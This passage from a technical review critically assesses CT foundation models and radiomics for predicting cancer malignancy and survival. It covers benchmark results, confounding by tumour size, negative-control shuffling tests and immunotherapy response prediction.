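Aerts and colleagues left every network unchanged and averaged the output of its last layer over the whole image to get an embedding. They made predictions with a nearest-neighbour method. To score a new nodule, the software finds the nodules with the most similar embeddings and calculates the proportion that were malignant. If 14 of the 20 closest nodules were malignant, the new one scores 0.7. The software chose the number of neighbours, between 1 and 50, separately for each run.

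The study tested the models on each dataset with ten-fold cross-validation. The software divides the patients into ten parts and scores each part in turn, using the other nine as the pool of possible neighbours. Every patient is tested once, always against neighbours from the same dataset, so none of the six results is an external validation of a finished predictor.

A nearest-neighbour predictor has almost nothing to train, so differences in the results mostly reflect the embeddings. But it uses every number in the embedding to compare scans. If only a few of several hundred numbers carry information about survival, the rest can obscure it. A linear probe can learn to give those few more weight.

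Aerts and colleagues also did no fine-tuning. They argue that a good embedding should already contain the useful information, and that its performance should correlate with performance after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that PASTA, which did well after fine-tuning in its developers' own tests, produced weaker embeddings here.

The size of the image crop also matters. Claessens, Viviers and colleagues (2025), who later reran the benchmark in *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers*, explain that each model receives the crop size and voxel spacing used in its own pretraining. FMCIB gets a small cube centred on the tumour. A model built to read whole chest scans gets a much larger region, and averaging its output over that region can dilute the signal from a small nodule. When Aerts and colleagues covered parts of each image to see which changed the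 embedding most, the tumour stood out for FMCIB and Models Genesis but not for CT-CLIP, Merlin or Voco. The benchmark is a fair test of which embedding to use for a tumour without fine-tuning, but a poorer guide to how much useful information about the scan a doctor could get from each network.

### Strong on one nodule dataset, weak on survival

All scores in this table are AUCs, with 95% intervals for the best model. In the survival tasks, the models predict whether a patient lived for two years after treatment.

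| Dataset | Cases | Task | Best model | Runner-up | Weakest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUNA16 | 677 nodules | Malignancy of lung nodule | FMCIB, 0.886 (0.871–0.900) | Models Genesis, 0.806 | Voco, 0.493 |
| Duke screening | 1,714 scans | Malignancy of lung nodule | FMCIB, 0.675 (0.655–0.696) | Models Genesis, 0.645 | CT-CLIP, 0.494 |
| LUNG1 | 421 patients | Survival, lung cancer | VISTA3D, 0.582 (0.545–0.620) | FMCIB and Models Genesis, 0.577 | CT-CLIP, 0.449 |
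| RADIO | 133 patients | Survival, lung cancer | VISTA3D, 0.622 (0.566–0.677) | CT-FM, 0.620 | Voco, 0.461 |
| C4KC-KiTS | 134 patients | Survival, kidney cancer | Models Genesis, 0.733 (0.670–0.796) | SuPreM, 0.718 | CT-FM, 0.463 |
| Colorectal liver metastases | 194 patients | Survival after liver surgery | FMCIB, 0.572 (0.509–0.644) | Models Genesis, 0.530 | Most others near 0.5 |

FMCIB ranked first on three datasets and Models Genesis ranked first or second on four, which supports Aerts and colleagues' description of both as consistently strong. But no model ranked first on every dataset, and survival scores were low except on the kidney dataset, ranging from 0.449 to 0.622 in lung cancer.

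The small datasets cannot settle the ranking. On RADIO, the top four models all scored between 0.609 and 0.622. The benchmark's intervals also look too narrow. They come from the ten cross-validation runs and probably understate how much the scores would change with different patients. The leading model's interval on RADIO is 0.11 wide, whereas Pai and colleagues resampled the same 133 patients and got an interval 0.24 wide for FMCIB.

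The same caution applies to the liver result. FMCIB was the only model clearly above chance there, and the lower end of its interval is 0.509. If ten models with no real signal each had a 2.5% probability of scoring clearly above chance, at least one would do so about one time in five. This assumes the models' errors are independent, which is not quite true. The kidney result is harder to explain by luck, since two models with different pretraining both exceeded 0.7, but it comes from only 134 patients at one medical centre.

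### What counts as malignant

The largest fall in the table is between the two lung nodule datasets. FMCIB dropped from 0.886 to 0.675, Models Genesis from 0.806 to 0.645 and VISTA3D from 0.711 to 0.607.

If the scores of benign and malignant nodules follow bell curves of equal width, a model set to catch 90% of cancers will also flag about a third of the benign nodules if its AUC is 0.886, and about three quarters if its AUC is 0.675.

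One likely reason is how the datasets were labelled. The LUNA16 labels are radiologists' ratings of the scans, so a network can in principle recover whatever the raters saw. The Duke labels record whether the patient turned out to have cancer, with pathology confirming the malignant cases. Some cancers look harmless on a scan and some scars look dangerous, so even a perfect reader of images would make mistakes on this dataset.

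There are other differences between the two datasets, though:

- **Patients.** LUNA16 mixes diagnostic and screening scans from several centres. The Duke scans all come from one health system's screening programme, where many nodules are small and ambiguous.
- **Marking of nodules.** At Duke, an AI program found the nodules and a medical student checked them, with a radiologist reviewing only some. A badly placed mark gives the network a badly centred crop.
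- **Rare cancers.** Suppose 5% of nodules are malignant and the predictor looks at ten neighbours. By chance alone, about 60% of nodules would have no malignant neighbour and would tie at a score of zero. The AUC counts a tie as half a correct answer, which pulls it towards 0.5.

The benchmark cannot show how much each of these contributed. A direct test would score the same nodules against both kinds of label. Until someone does that, the Duke figure is the better estimate of how well these embeddings detect cancer.

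### Stable embeddings that predict nothing

Aerts and colleagues also repeated the two stability tests that Pai and colleagues had used for FMCIB. On the RIDER repeat scans, they measured the cosine similarity between each patient's two embeddings. Most models scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but CT-CLIP scored 0.93 and Merlin 0.81.

Voco was among the models with nearly identical embeddings on both scans. But those embeddings predicted no better than guessing on three of the datasets, with an AUC of 0.493 on LUNA16, 0.507 on the Duke scans and 0.461 on RADIO.

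Voco did badly on the second stability test. The team shifted the centre of each tumour at random, as in the FMCIB study, and checked whether the predictions stayed in the same category. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Voco's kappa was 0.05, compared with 0.70 for FMCIB and 0.90 for CT-FM, the highest of any model.

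Voco's embeddings hardly change between scans, yet its predictions are erratic, possibly because the embeddings are similar for all patients. Suppose patient A's embedding is (10, 0.1) and patient B's is (10, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.99995. If a rescan moves A to (10, 0.2), the similarity between A's two scans is also 0.99995, which looks excellent, but A is now indistinguishable from B. A tiny shift can therefore change a patient's nearest neighbours. Unlike cosine similarity between repeat scans, the intraclass correlation that Pai and colleagues used for FMCIB's survival scores would reveal this problem, because it compares the variation between scans with the variation between patients.

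CT-FM was the most consistent model when the centre point moved, but the worst at predicting kidney cancer survival. Aerts and colleagues write that better performance often went with better robustness, but three models that ranked below FMCIB overall were more consistent than FMCIB in this test.

### Whether more pretraining data helps

Models Genesis is the oldest of the ten models and was pretrained on the least data. It has about 7 million weights, compared with 295 million for Voco. It beat Voco on all six datasets and CT-FM on five, although both were pretrained on more than 200 times as many scans. Its pretraining scans came from LUNA16, which may have helped it on that dataset but cannot explain its lead on kidney cancer.

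Aerts and colleagues suggest that learning to repair corrupted images makes an embedding robust to noise, which is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it. The models differ in pretraining task, network design, crop size and amount of data, so the results show that 150,000 scans do not guarantee a useful tumour embedding, but not that extra scans are useless when everything else stays the same.

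#### SPECTRE on the same benchmark

Claessens and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology, provide the closest comparison. They pretrained their model, SPECTRE, on 229,619 CT series from public sources, more than half of them from a US lung cancer screening trial. They trained it first on the images alone, then by matching some of the scans to radiology reports. They then tested SPECTRE and the ten earlier models on TumorImagingBench.

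SPECTRE had the highest AUC on four of the six datasets: both sets of lung nodules, LUNG1 and the kidney cancers. It did not lead on RADIO or the liver metastases, where Claessens and colleagues report generally low scores and wide intervals for every model. For those two datasets, they doubled the width of SPECTRE's input region so that every tumour would fit. This was sensible, but it made the procedure slightly different across datasets.

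This is the best evidence for larger models on these six tasks, and it comes from a group with no stake in FMCIB. But SPECTRE had only about 1.4 times as much data as Voco, which scored near chance on several of the same tests, so much of the difference must come from how SPECTRE learned from its scans.

#### Curia, in two sizes

Dancette, Khlaut and colleagues (2025), in *Curia*, describe a model from the French company Raidium that learned from about 150,000 CT and MRI exams at one private hospital. It processes scans slice by slice. There are two versions. Curia-B has 86 million weights and learned from 20 million slices, while Curia-L has 300 million weights and learned from about 200 million. The team left both networks unchanged and trained small predictors on their output. These are the results for cancer diagnosis and survival, next to two earlier models trained on medical images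 and text:

| Task | Curia-B | Curia-L | MedImageInsight | BiomedCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung nodules, LUNA16 (AUC) | 0.950 | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.887 |
| Kidney tumour or cyst (AUC) | 0.744 | 0.803 | 0.678 | 0.630 |
| Kidney cancer survival (C-index) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The larger version, trained on ten times the data, did better on one of three tasks. On lung nodules, none of the differences from the two comparison models was statistically significant. Dancette and colleagues used the same 170 test nodules as Pai and colleagues, so their scores can be compared with FMCIB's, which were 0.944 with fine-tuning and 0.882 without it. Curia-B matched the fine-tuned FMCIB without any fine-tuning.

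Local tumour stage, which doctors record anyway, predicted kidney cancer survival with a C-index of 0.66. Curia-B scored higher and Curia-L scored lower, so Dancette and colleagues' conclusion that the model surpasses the score used in clinical practice is true of only one version. The cohort had 183 patients, whom they had to divide between training and testing.

They also call their set of tasks an "external validation benchmark". The images come from outside the hospital that supplied the pretraining scans, which makes this a fair test of whether the embeddings transfer. But for each of these three tasks (nodules, kidney tumours and survival), the team trained a predictor on part of a public dataset and tested it on another part, so no finished predictor was tested on patients from a new source.

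The MedImageInsight column shows how much the choice of predictor matters. In TumorImagingBench, the model had an AUC between 0.5 and 0.7 on LUNA16. Here it reached 0.922 on a subset of the same nodules, with the network unchanged in both cases. Aerts and colleagues averaged its output over all slices and looked up nearest neighbours, whereas Dancette and colleagues trained a predictor on its output and chose the best settings on separate validation cases. The gap of more than 0.2 from the prediction method alone is as large as most gaps between models in the benchmark. *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026) criticises most published comparisons for fixing a single classifier, which leaves it unclear how best to use such embeddings.

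#### VoxelFM and lung cancer survival

Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, pretrained a model called VoxelFM on 137,107 CT studies without text. They compared it with four models trained on scans paired with text, including Merlin and CT-CLIP. The only cancer outcome they tested was survival in LUNG1, using 356 scans split into training, validation and test sets. They had kept LUNG1 out of the pretraining data, but again the training and test patients came from the same Dutch hospital.

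VoxelFM had a C-index of 0.602, with an interval of 0.502 to 0.702. Merlin had 0.533, and the other three had between 0.465 and 0.500. According to the abstract, VoxelFM was the only model to predict survival above chance. This is correct for the C-index, though the lower end of the interval is only 0.002 above chance. For survival at three years, VoxelFM's AUC was 0.650 with a standard error of 0.083, which gives an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.81 that includes chance.

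The difference between VoxelFM and Merlin was also not significant (P = 0.30). The data are too limited to support the inference by Moreno-Aguado and colleagues that self-supervised features captured information about prognosis while features learned from language did not. If there is a real difference, the amount of data is not the obvious cause, because M3D, one of the text-trained models, had 120,000 scans, nearly as many as VoxelFM, and scored 0.465. The comparison also left out FMCIB and CT-FM.

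#### Two million volumes

In *nnFoundation*, the largest attempt so far, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) assembled 2.1 million scan volumes from 125 sources. Nearly three quarters are MRI, and about 570,000 are CT. The team pretrained two networks of different designs to fill in masked parts of the images, then fine-tuned them on a wide range of tasks.

For outlining organs and tumours, one of the two nnFoundation networks was clearly ahead of earlier foundation models. The advantage almost disappears in classification, which is closer to the biomarker question. Over eight datasets, the better nnFoundation network had a mean AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.749 for CT-FM, 0.744 for VISTA3D and 0.739 for Curia. The nnFoundation network had the best average rank, but its lead over these three was within the margin of error. The eight datasets include conditions other than cancer, so the averages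 are weak evidence about tumours in particular.

External partners tested nnFoundation on their own data, which the core team could not access, and found that pretraining helped. The tests covered outlining and lung nodule detection, but not nodule malignancy, cancer stage or patient survival.

CT-FM was often mediocre when its embeddings of single tumours were used unchanged, but it equalled a model trained on 14 times as many scans when it was fine-tuned and given whole regions of the body as input. The tasks also differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the ranking in TumorImagingBench would hold if the models were fine-tuned.

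Harsy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their gains come from scale, variety, the mix of scan types or careful data selection. To find out, they would have to pretrain the models again, changing one factor at a time, and their evaluation alone had already used more than 50,000 processor hours on high-end chips. In smaller development tests, a bigger network helped one of their two designs but did not consistently help the other.

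Cortina Uribe, Poulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget*, isolated the effect of network size. They pretrained networks with 7, 25 and 91 million weights on the same collection of about 150,000 scans from radiotherapy sessions in Copenhagen. They then tested the networks on tasks that included predicting tumour stage and lymph node stage in patients with head and neck cancer. Network size had only a small and inconsistent effect. The test set for staging had about 70 patients from the same hospital, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also did not vary the number of patients used for pretraining.

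There is no good evidence yet that pretraining on many more scans, by itself, improves predictions of malignancy or survival on CT, but there is fair evidence that the pretraining task, the crop and the final predictor each matter a great deal. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026), another benchmark of unchanged CT embeddings, cites two newer models, Pillar-0 and Curia-2, that were not among the ten.

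### Choosing a model for liver metastases

For *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026) had to choose which model to start from when building a predictor with data from 2,437 patients from Kaunas, Gdańsk, Umeå and Pisa. The predictor had to distinguish patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver from patients with other liver lesions or none.

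They first fitted a logistic regression to the unchanged embeddings of five models. UMedPT, which was trained on about 4 million labelled images from 15 datasets, had the highest AUC at 0.81, followed by CT-FM (0.74), Models Genesis (0.73), FMCIB (0.70) and Med3D (0.66). FMCIB came fourth here, although it led on three datasets in TumorImagingBench. It was trained on 50 mm cubes centred on a lesion, but in this test its input was a crop of the entire liver with no lesion marked. A general ranking would have been a poor guide for this project, so trying several models on its own data was the right approach.

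Mali and colleagues then fine-tuned UMedPT. On 733 held-out patients from the same four hospitals, its AUC was 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91), ranging from 0.79 in Pisa to 0.92 in Kaunas.

These figures are harder to interpret because the pooled hospitals had very different shares of patients with metastases: 48% in Kaunas, 42% in Gdańsk, 13% in Pisa and 7% in Umeå. A program that ranked the 733 test patients only by their hospital's rate would have an AUC of about 0.72, higher than FMCIB and Med3D scored in the first comparison. If embeddings contain traces of the scanner or the imaging protocol, a classifier could use them to infer the hospital and improve its score.

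The team tried a statistical correction that removes differences between centres from the embeddings, and UMedPT's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.72. They took this to mean that the embeddings were already robust to differences between sites. But the AUC could also have fallen because the classifier had been relying on which hospital a scan came from, or because the correction removed real signs of disease, since disease and hospital were so closely linked. The fine-tuned model's results within each hospital are more reassuring, because the hospital's identity cannot help there. However, the Umeå test set had only eight patients with metastases, and the model detected half of them.

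The study's external test used 197 patients from the public collection that TumorImagingBench also uses for liver metastases. All 197 had metastases, and the model correctly flagged 85% of them. Without patients who had no metastases, the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every scan would have scored 100%. The abstract's AUC of 0.90 was calculated on these patients combined with the 733 from the four hospitals. Every patient without metastases in that calculation came from a hospital that had also supplied training data.

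## Lung cancer survival and the problem of tumour size

FMCIB's AUC of 0.638 for two-year survival comes from the LUNG1 scans. In 2014 researchers used the same scans to build what became one of the best-known radiomics models. It seemed to predict survival from tumour texture, and it worked at several other hospitals. A later team, which included the model's first author, found that it was mostly measuring tumour size. A model can predict survival this way but give doctors no more information than a simple size measurement would, and this may also be true of FMCIB.

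### LUNG1 and RADIO

LUNG1 contains 422 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type. All but one have an outline of the tumour, according to *Data Sources*, a page from the Toronto laboratory BHKLab. Two others lack survival data. Gaps like these help explain why some papers report 420 or 421 patients.

RADIO, the other collection in FMCIB's survival test, has 211 patients. Researchers often train a survival model on LUNG1 and test it on RADIO. In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Nils Neukirch, Martin Maurer and Nils Strodthoff, who work in Oldenburg, give figures that show how different the patients are:

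| | LUNG1 | RADIO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual treatment | Radiotherapy | Surgery |
| Median tumour volume | 39 ml | 8 ml |
| Width of a sphere with that volume | 4.2 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Tumour stage T1 or T2 (less advanced) | 59% | 82% |
| Squamous cell cancers | 40% | 17% |

### The 2014 signature

Hugo Aerts, later a co-author of FMCIB, and colleagues started with 440 radiomics features. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a German commentary, explain that the team picked one feature from each of four groups, looking for those that were stable and closely related to survival:

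- energy, the sum of the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour;
- compactness, which compares the tumour's shape with a sphere;
- grey-level non-uniformity, a texture feature computed from runs of neighbouring voxels with the same brightness;
- the same texture feature, computed after a wavelet filter has separated fine detail from coarse.

A Cox regression fitted to the LUNG1 patients combined the four features into a risk score, called a radiomic signature. The signature had a C-index of 0.65 to 0.69 in three outside datasets, one of lung cancer and two of head and neck cancer. Researchers later validated it on three more, including one of 293 German patients with head and neck cancer. Few imaging biomarkers have been validated on as many outside datasets. Because the signature also worked on a different cancer, it seemed to measure something general about tumours.

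It had, but the general property was largely tumour size. Two tumours made of identical tissue might contain 1,000 and 8,000 voxels, which makes the second twice as wide. If the average squared brightness is 1,600 in both, their energies are 1.6 million and 12.8 million, an eightfold difference due only to size.

Grey-level non-uniformity has the same weakness, but the weakness is harder to spot because people classify this feature as texture. The software counts the runs at each brightness level, squares the counts, adds them up and divides by the total number of runs. If the small tumour has 50 runs at each of two levels, the result is (50² + 50²)/100 = 50. The large tumour has about eight times as many runs, so its result is about (400² + 400²)/800 = 400.

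The way the team selected features probably made this more likely. A tumour's volume changes little between two scans taken on the same day, and it predicts survival, so a search for stable, prognostic features will tend to find those that track volume.

### Scrambling the voxels

Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, refitted the four-feature model and tested it with a negative control. A negative control repeats an experiment without the supposed cause, so that the effect ought to disappear. Here the supposed cause was the brightness and texture of the tumour. The procedure was as follows:

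1. Keep the outline of each tumour, so that its volume and shape stay the same.
2. Move the brightness values in the scan to random positions, which destroys the texture.
3. Recompute the four features within the outline and work out each patient's risk score.
4. Compare the C-index with the original. If the model relied on texture, the C-index should fall towards 0.5. If it barely changes, the model must be using something that shuffling left alone.
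5. Rank the patients by tumour volume alone, to see whether volume is enough to explain the result.

The original model had a C-index of 0.64 in patients with head and neck cancer. With shuffled scans it was again 0.64, and in lung cancer it was 0.60. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64. Three of the four features had rank correlations with volume between 0.76 and 0.99, where 1 means that the feature and volume rank patients in exactly the same order.

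The energy example shows why shuffling made so little difference. After the shuffle, each tumour contains a random sample of brightness values from its scan. The average squared brightness will differ from the original 1,600, but it will be about the same in both tumours if the two scans are similar. The larger tumour still has eight times as many voxels, so it has about eight times the energy.

Welch and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume. Shuffling preserves shape as well as volume, and compactness, the fourth feature, was only weakly related to volume. Putz and Fietkau point out that compactness still helped to predict survival in a model that included volume. They also note that the 2014 paper had reported a small, statistically significant gain from using the signature and volume together. In the three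 outside datasets, the C-index rose from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68. The two studies computed the features with different software and used different head and neck patients, so their tests were not identical. Volume seems to have supplied most of the signature's performance, and the other information added a little.

Repeated external validation had not revealed the problem of tumour size, and more of it wouldn't have helped, because large tumours are dangerous at every hospital and a model that measures size will usually pass. External validation tests whether a prediction holds for new patients, but not what the prediction depends on.

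### Size in an embedding

An embedding can still reflect tumour size even though nobody chooses its features by hand. FMCIB's 50 mm cube has a volume of 125 ml. If the tumour fits inside, the median LUNG1 tumour fills 31% of the cube and the median RADIO tumour less than 7%. Tumour tissue is much denser than the air-filled lung around it, so even the average brightness of the cube would be a rough measure of tumour size.

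The shuffling test is harder to apply to a neural network. Radiomics software receives the tumour outline separately from the scan, so it can still count the tumour's voxels after a shuffle. FMCIB receives only the image. If researchers shuffle the whole scan, the tumour becomes indistinguishable from its surroundings and the network loses the information about its size. Its predictions will then fall to chance even if they had depended only on size.

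Shuffling only the voxels inside the tumour leaves a patch of noise that usually still has a visible edge. If the network predicts survival as well as before, it evidently doesn't need the tumour's texture. A drop in performance wouldn't prove that it was using texture, though, because it might have failed only because the image was so unlike anything in its pretraining.

The software package READII can make such images. Its page, *Radiomic Extraction and Analysis for DICOM Images*, lists options to shuffle or randomise voxels in the whole image, inside the tumour or outside it. Changing only the voxels outside the tumour could show whether a model relies on the tumour's surroundings.

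A related framework, READII-2-ROQC, builds the controls into a survival analysis. BHKLab's *Usage Guide* describes how the framework creates the altered scans, extracts features from each version and applies a signature with fixed weights, such as a refitted version of the 2014 model. The framework also correlates feature values from the original and shuffled images. A supposed texture feature that ranks patients in nearly the same order after shuffling is measuring something other than texture. The datasets include LUNG1 and RADCURE, a collection of 3,346 patients with head and neck cancer. The example settings resample a cropped image to a cube of 50 voxels a side, the same size as FMCIB's input. The guide gives no results for any model, so it doesn't show whether embeddings add information beyond volume.

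### Pretrained models against radiomics

The Oldenburg benchmark compares foundation models directly with radiomics, a comparison FMCIB's developers had left out. Neukirch and colleagues trained predictors on 338 LUNG1 patients and tested them on the other 84 and on RADIO. They combined several standard classifiers with Curia, its successor Curia-2, DINOv3 (a network pretrained on ordinary photographs) and two sets of radiomics features. They also tried giving the pretrained networks only the tumour, only the lungs or the full scan. They scored each configuration by the lower of its AUCs in the two test groups.

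For two-year survival, radiomics had the highest median score, but the best pretrained configurations scored at least as high as the best radiomics ones. Curia-2 reached 0.616 using only the outline of the lungs, while one of the stronger radiomics configurations scored 0.589. The choice of classifier mattered slightly more than the choice of feature set. Switching from the worst classifier to the best raised the score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.11 for switching feature sets.

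The results on other tasks fit what each method measures. Radiomics had the highest median for tumour stage, which depends partly on size. Curia had the highest median for telling squamous cell cancers from other types, with a best score of 0.632. Squamous cancers tend to start near the centre of the chest and can block an airway, so the surrounding lung contains information that features computed inside the tumour would not include.

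The team recommends Curia with a tumour outline and the CatBoost classifier as a "safe default". This configuration had the best average rank across survival, stage and tissue type. But for survival it scored only 0.543 and ranked 61st, which makes it a poor choice for anyone interested mainly in survival.

None of this shows that the pretrained models capture more than tumour size. The benchmark includes no survival prediction from volume or stage alone, and its radiomics features combine volume with about a hundred others. Neukirch and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Braghetto and colleagues in 2022, that gives little reason to expect a large gain from learned features. In that comparison, radiomics reached an AUC of 0.67 for survival with or without deep-learning features, and deep learning alone reached 0.63.

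#### Choosing the winner on the test patients

The design allows roughly 300 configurations for each classification task. The team ranked them by their scores on the test patients and reported those same scores for the top configurations. Some of these scores will have been inflated by chance, and no further group of patients was available to measure by how much.

By a rough calculation based on the size of the two test groups, if all 300 configurations were useless and their scores were independent, one or two would still score above 0.60 in both groups. The real configurations are closely related, so they give fewer independent chances for a lucky score. Still, only a handful scored above 0.60 for survival, and such scores are weak evidence that one configuration is better than another. The medians are more trustworthy because they don't depend on a few lucky results.

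Taking the lower of two AUCs instead biases the estimate downward. A configuration with a true AUC of 0.60 in both groups would average about 0.56 on this measure, because one of the two results usually falls below 0.60 by chance. The default's 0.543 may therefore understate its true performance. To avoid the selection problem, the team could have chosen a configuration by cross-validation within the 338 training patients and then tested only that one.

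#### Why RADIO shrank to 63 patients

Pai and colleagues used 133 RADIO patients for FMCIB, close to the 143 who have a tumour outline. They needed the outline to find the centre of each tumour. Neukirch and colleagues had usable survival labels for only 63 RADIO patients, and they don't explain why so many labels are missing.

Of the 63 RADIO patients in the test, 36 (57%) died within two years. This is almost the same as the 60% in LUNG1, even though RADIO patients had smaller tumours and usually had surgery. One possible explanation is that the labels came from a column that records the time from diagnosis or treatment to death. Patients who were still alive would have no entry in that column and so would be left out of the test.

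If so, the RADIO test compares patients who died early with patients who died later, and leaves out those who did best. This is a different and probably harder task than the one FMCIB was tested on, so its AUC of 0.653 on RADIO is not comparable with the scores in this benchmark. Even if the labels are missing for a harmless reason, 63 patients is a very small sample. A useless model would have an AUC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of samples this size.

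### Head and neck cancer, and kidney cancer

Schmitz, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using the RADCURE dataset in *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches*. They predicted which patients' cancer would spread to distant organs within two years, training on 1,819 patients and testing on 508 others, all from one Toronto hospital. The foundation model was Google's CT Foundation, pretrained on more than 500,000 CT images paired with radiology reports.

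The abstract says that CT Foundation outperformed radiomics, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.772. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.19, before correction for multiple comparisons), and with another type of classifier it vanished:

| Input to the second classifier | AUC (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| CT Foundation and clinical data | 0.791 (0.737–0.846) |
| Radiomics and clinical data | 0.792 (0.737–0.847) |
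| Clinical data alone | 0.771 (0.711–0.832) |

Most of the predictive performance came from the clinical data, which were 14 facts such as age, smoking history and cancer stage. Adding either kind of image feature raised the AUC by about 0.02, a small gain compared with the width of the intervals. When the team trained the first classifier without clinical data, the AUC was 0.707 for CT Foundation and 0.718 for radiomics.

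The supplement also lists 30 radiomics features that a selection algorithm picked for the second classifier. Twelve are versions of grey-level non-uniformity, including the wavelet version from the 2014 signature. Five more measure length, diameter or surface area. Automatic selection had again readily picked up tumour size, seven years after Welch and colleagues published their warning.

Radiomics did better than a pretrained model used alone in a kidney cancer study. *Complementary Roles of Radiomics and Foundation Representations in Renal Cell Carcinoma Classification* (Liang, Bhattacharjee and Campbell, 2026) tested how well each could distinguish clear-cell tumours, a common subtype, from other kidney cancers. Radiomics had an AUC of 0.744, while MedVAE, an auto-encoder pretrained on medical images, had 0.595 on slices and 0.632 on volumes. The best combination of the two reached 0.827.

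This suggests that the two kinds of feature can contain different information, but the test had only about 60 patients, and the reported specificities imply that just 18 of them had one of the other subtypes. Auto-encoders also did worst in FMCIB's comparison of pretraining methods, so MedVAE may be a poor representative of pretrained models. Because the task was to identify a subtype, the result provides little evidence about survival.

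### When a marker of size is still useful

A marker can correlate with tumour size and still contain extra information. Large tumours often outgrow their blood supply, and their dead centres change the texture on a scan, so a marker that detects this change will also correlate with volume. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* compared models by how closely their predictions followed volume, and the best ones had a low but non-zero correlation.

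A model that performs only as well as radiomics could still be the better choice if it saves work. CT Foundation matched radiomics without an outline of the tumour, although Schmitz and colleagues used the tumour's location to crop the scans before uploading them.

How much work FMCIB saves depends on the clinic. Radiotherapy teams outline the tumour anyway to aim the beam, and both LUNG1 and RADCURE consist of radiotherapy patients. FMCIB would save more work when patients are having surgery or drug treatment. But if the model mainly contributes an estimate of size, it should be compared with the tumour's diameter, which radiologists often measure already. Measuring a diameter takes two clicks, while FMCIB needs one to mark the tumour's centre.

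The claim that a marker reveals something new about the tumour requires a stricter test. Researchers fit two survival models to the same training patients. The first uses tumour volume and stage, along with other facts that doctors already have, such as age. The second uses all of these plus the new marker. In a Cox model, the second would be

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ log V + β₂ S + β₃ M)

- h(t) is a patient's risk of dying at time t, given survival until then.
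- h₀(t) is the baseline risk, which is the same for everyone.
- V is tumour volume, S is stage and M is the marker.
- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are weights that the software fits to the training patients.

If M only repeats the information in V and S, β₃ should be close to zero. But a nonzero weight in the training data doesn't prove that M adds information, because an extra variable can always fit some chance pattern. The researchers therefore freeze both models and compare them on patients from another hospital. If the C-index rises from 0.66 to 0.68, the marker puts a net 200 more of every 10,000 comparable pairs in the right order. The researchers resample the test patients and score both models on each sample to get a confidence interval for the difference. They then use net benefit to assess whether the improvement would change enough treatment decisions to matter.

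The first model has to include tumour volume as well as stage. Stage sorts tumours into broad groups, so two tumours at the same stage can differ greatly in volume. If the model included only stage, a marker that just measured size more finely would seem to add information, even though it would add nothing to a model that included volume.

Neither the FMCIB paper nor the Oldenburg benchmark includes this comparison. The public LUNG1 dataset has the data for a first attempt, with a tumour outline for 421 of its 422 patients and a stage for the same number.

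## Predicting response to immunotherapy from CT scans

A marker that improves a survival forecast may not help a doctor choose a treatment, because that choice depends on how much a drug would change the patient's outcome. Immunotherapy drugs, which help the immune system attack a tumour, give long-term benefit to only 20% to 30% of lung cancer patients, according to UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026). Doctors decide who should have them largely by measuring PD-L1, a protein in tumour tissue, but PD-L1 does not reliably predict who will benefit. Several groups are trying to predict response from CT scans instead.

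### A CT score for treatment before surgery

*A Foundation Model Based CT Biomarker for Non‐Invasive Prediction of Response* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that uses a CT scan taken before treatment to predict pathological complete response in people with non-small-cell lung cancer who have chemotherapy and immunotherapy together before surgery. Pathological complete response means that pathologists find no living cancer cells in the removed tumour or lymph nodes.

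The team started from Voco, the network from *Large-Scale 3D Medical Image Pre-training with Geometric Context Priors* (2024) whose unchanged embeddings did badly in TumorImagingBench. Xu and colleagues changed the network considerably:

1. They trained a separate network to turn scans with slices up to 5 mm thick into synthetic 1 mm slices, using 2,494 pairs of thick and thin scans.
2. They continued Voco's self-supervised training on 6,643 chest scans.
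3. They fine-tuned the result on 461 patients to outline the tumour and predict complete response at the same time. The outline feeds into the prediction, which steers the classifier towards the tumour.

The training loss gives the two tasks equal weight. For the outline, the loss is 1 minus the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the network's and radiologist's outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. If each outline contains 10 ml and they share 8 ml, the Dice score is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2.

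The patients came from five Chinese hospitals. Of the 916 who had the treatment and then surgery between December 2018 and March 2024, the team excluded 212 for missing scans and two for other reasons, leaving 702. The study did not include people who stopped treatment early or whose cancer grew too much for an operation, and a doctor using the score before treatment can't know which patients those will be.

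The last column of the table gives the AUC of a predictor based only on whether the tumour is a squamous cell cancer. These values are calculated from the paper's patient counts.

| Hospital | Patients | Complete response | CT score, AUC (95% interval) | Squamous type alone, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai Pulmonary and Peking University Cancer (training) | 461 | 37% | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.57 |
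| Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center | 99 | 33% | 0.75 (0.66–0.84) | 0.45 |
| Zhongshan, Shanghai | 72 | 46% | 0.85 (0.76–0.92) | 0.64 |
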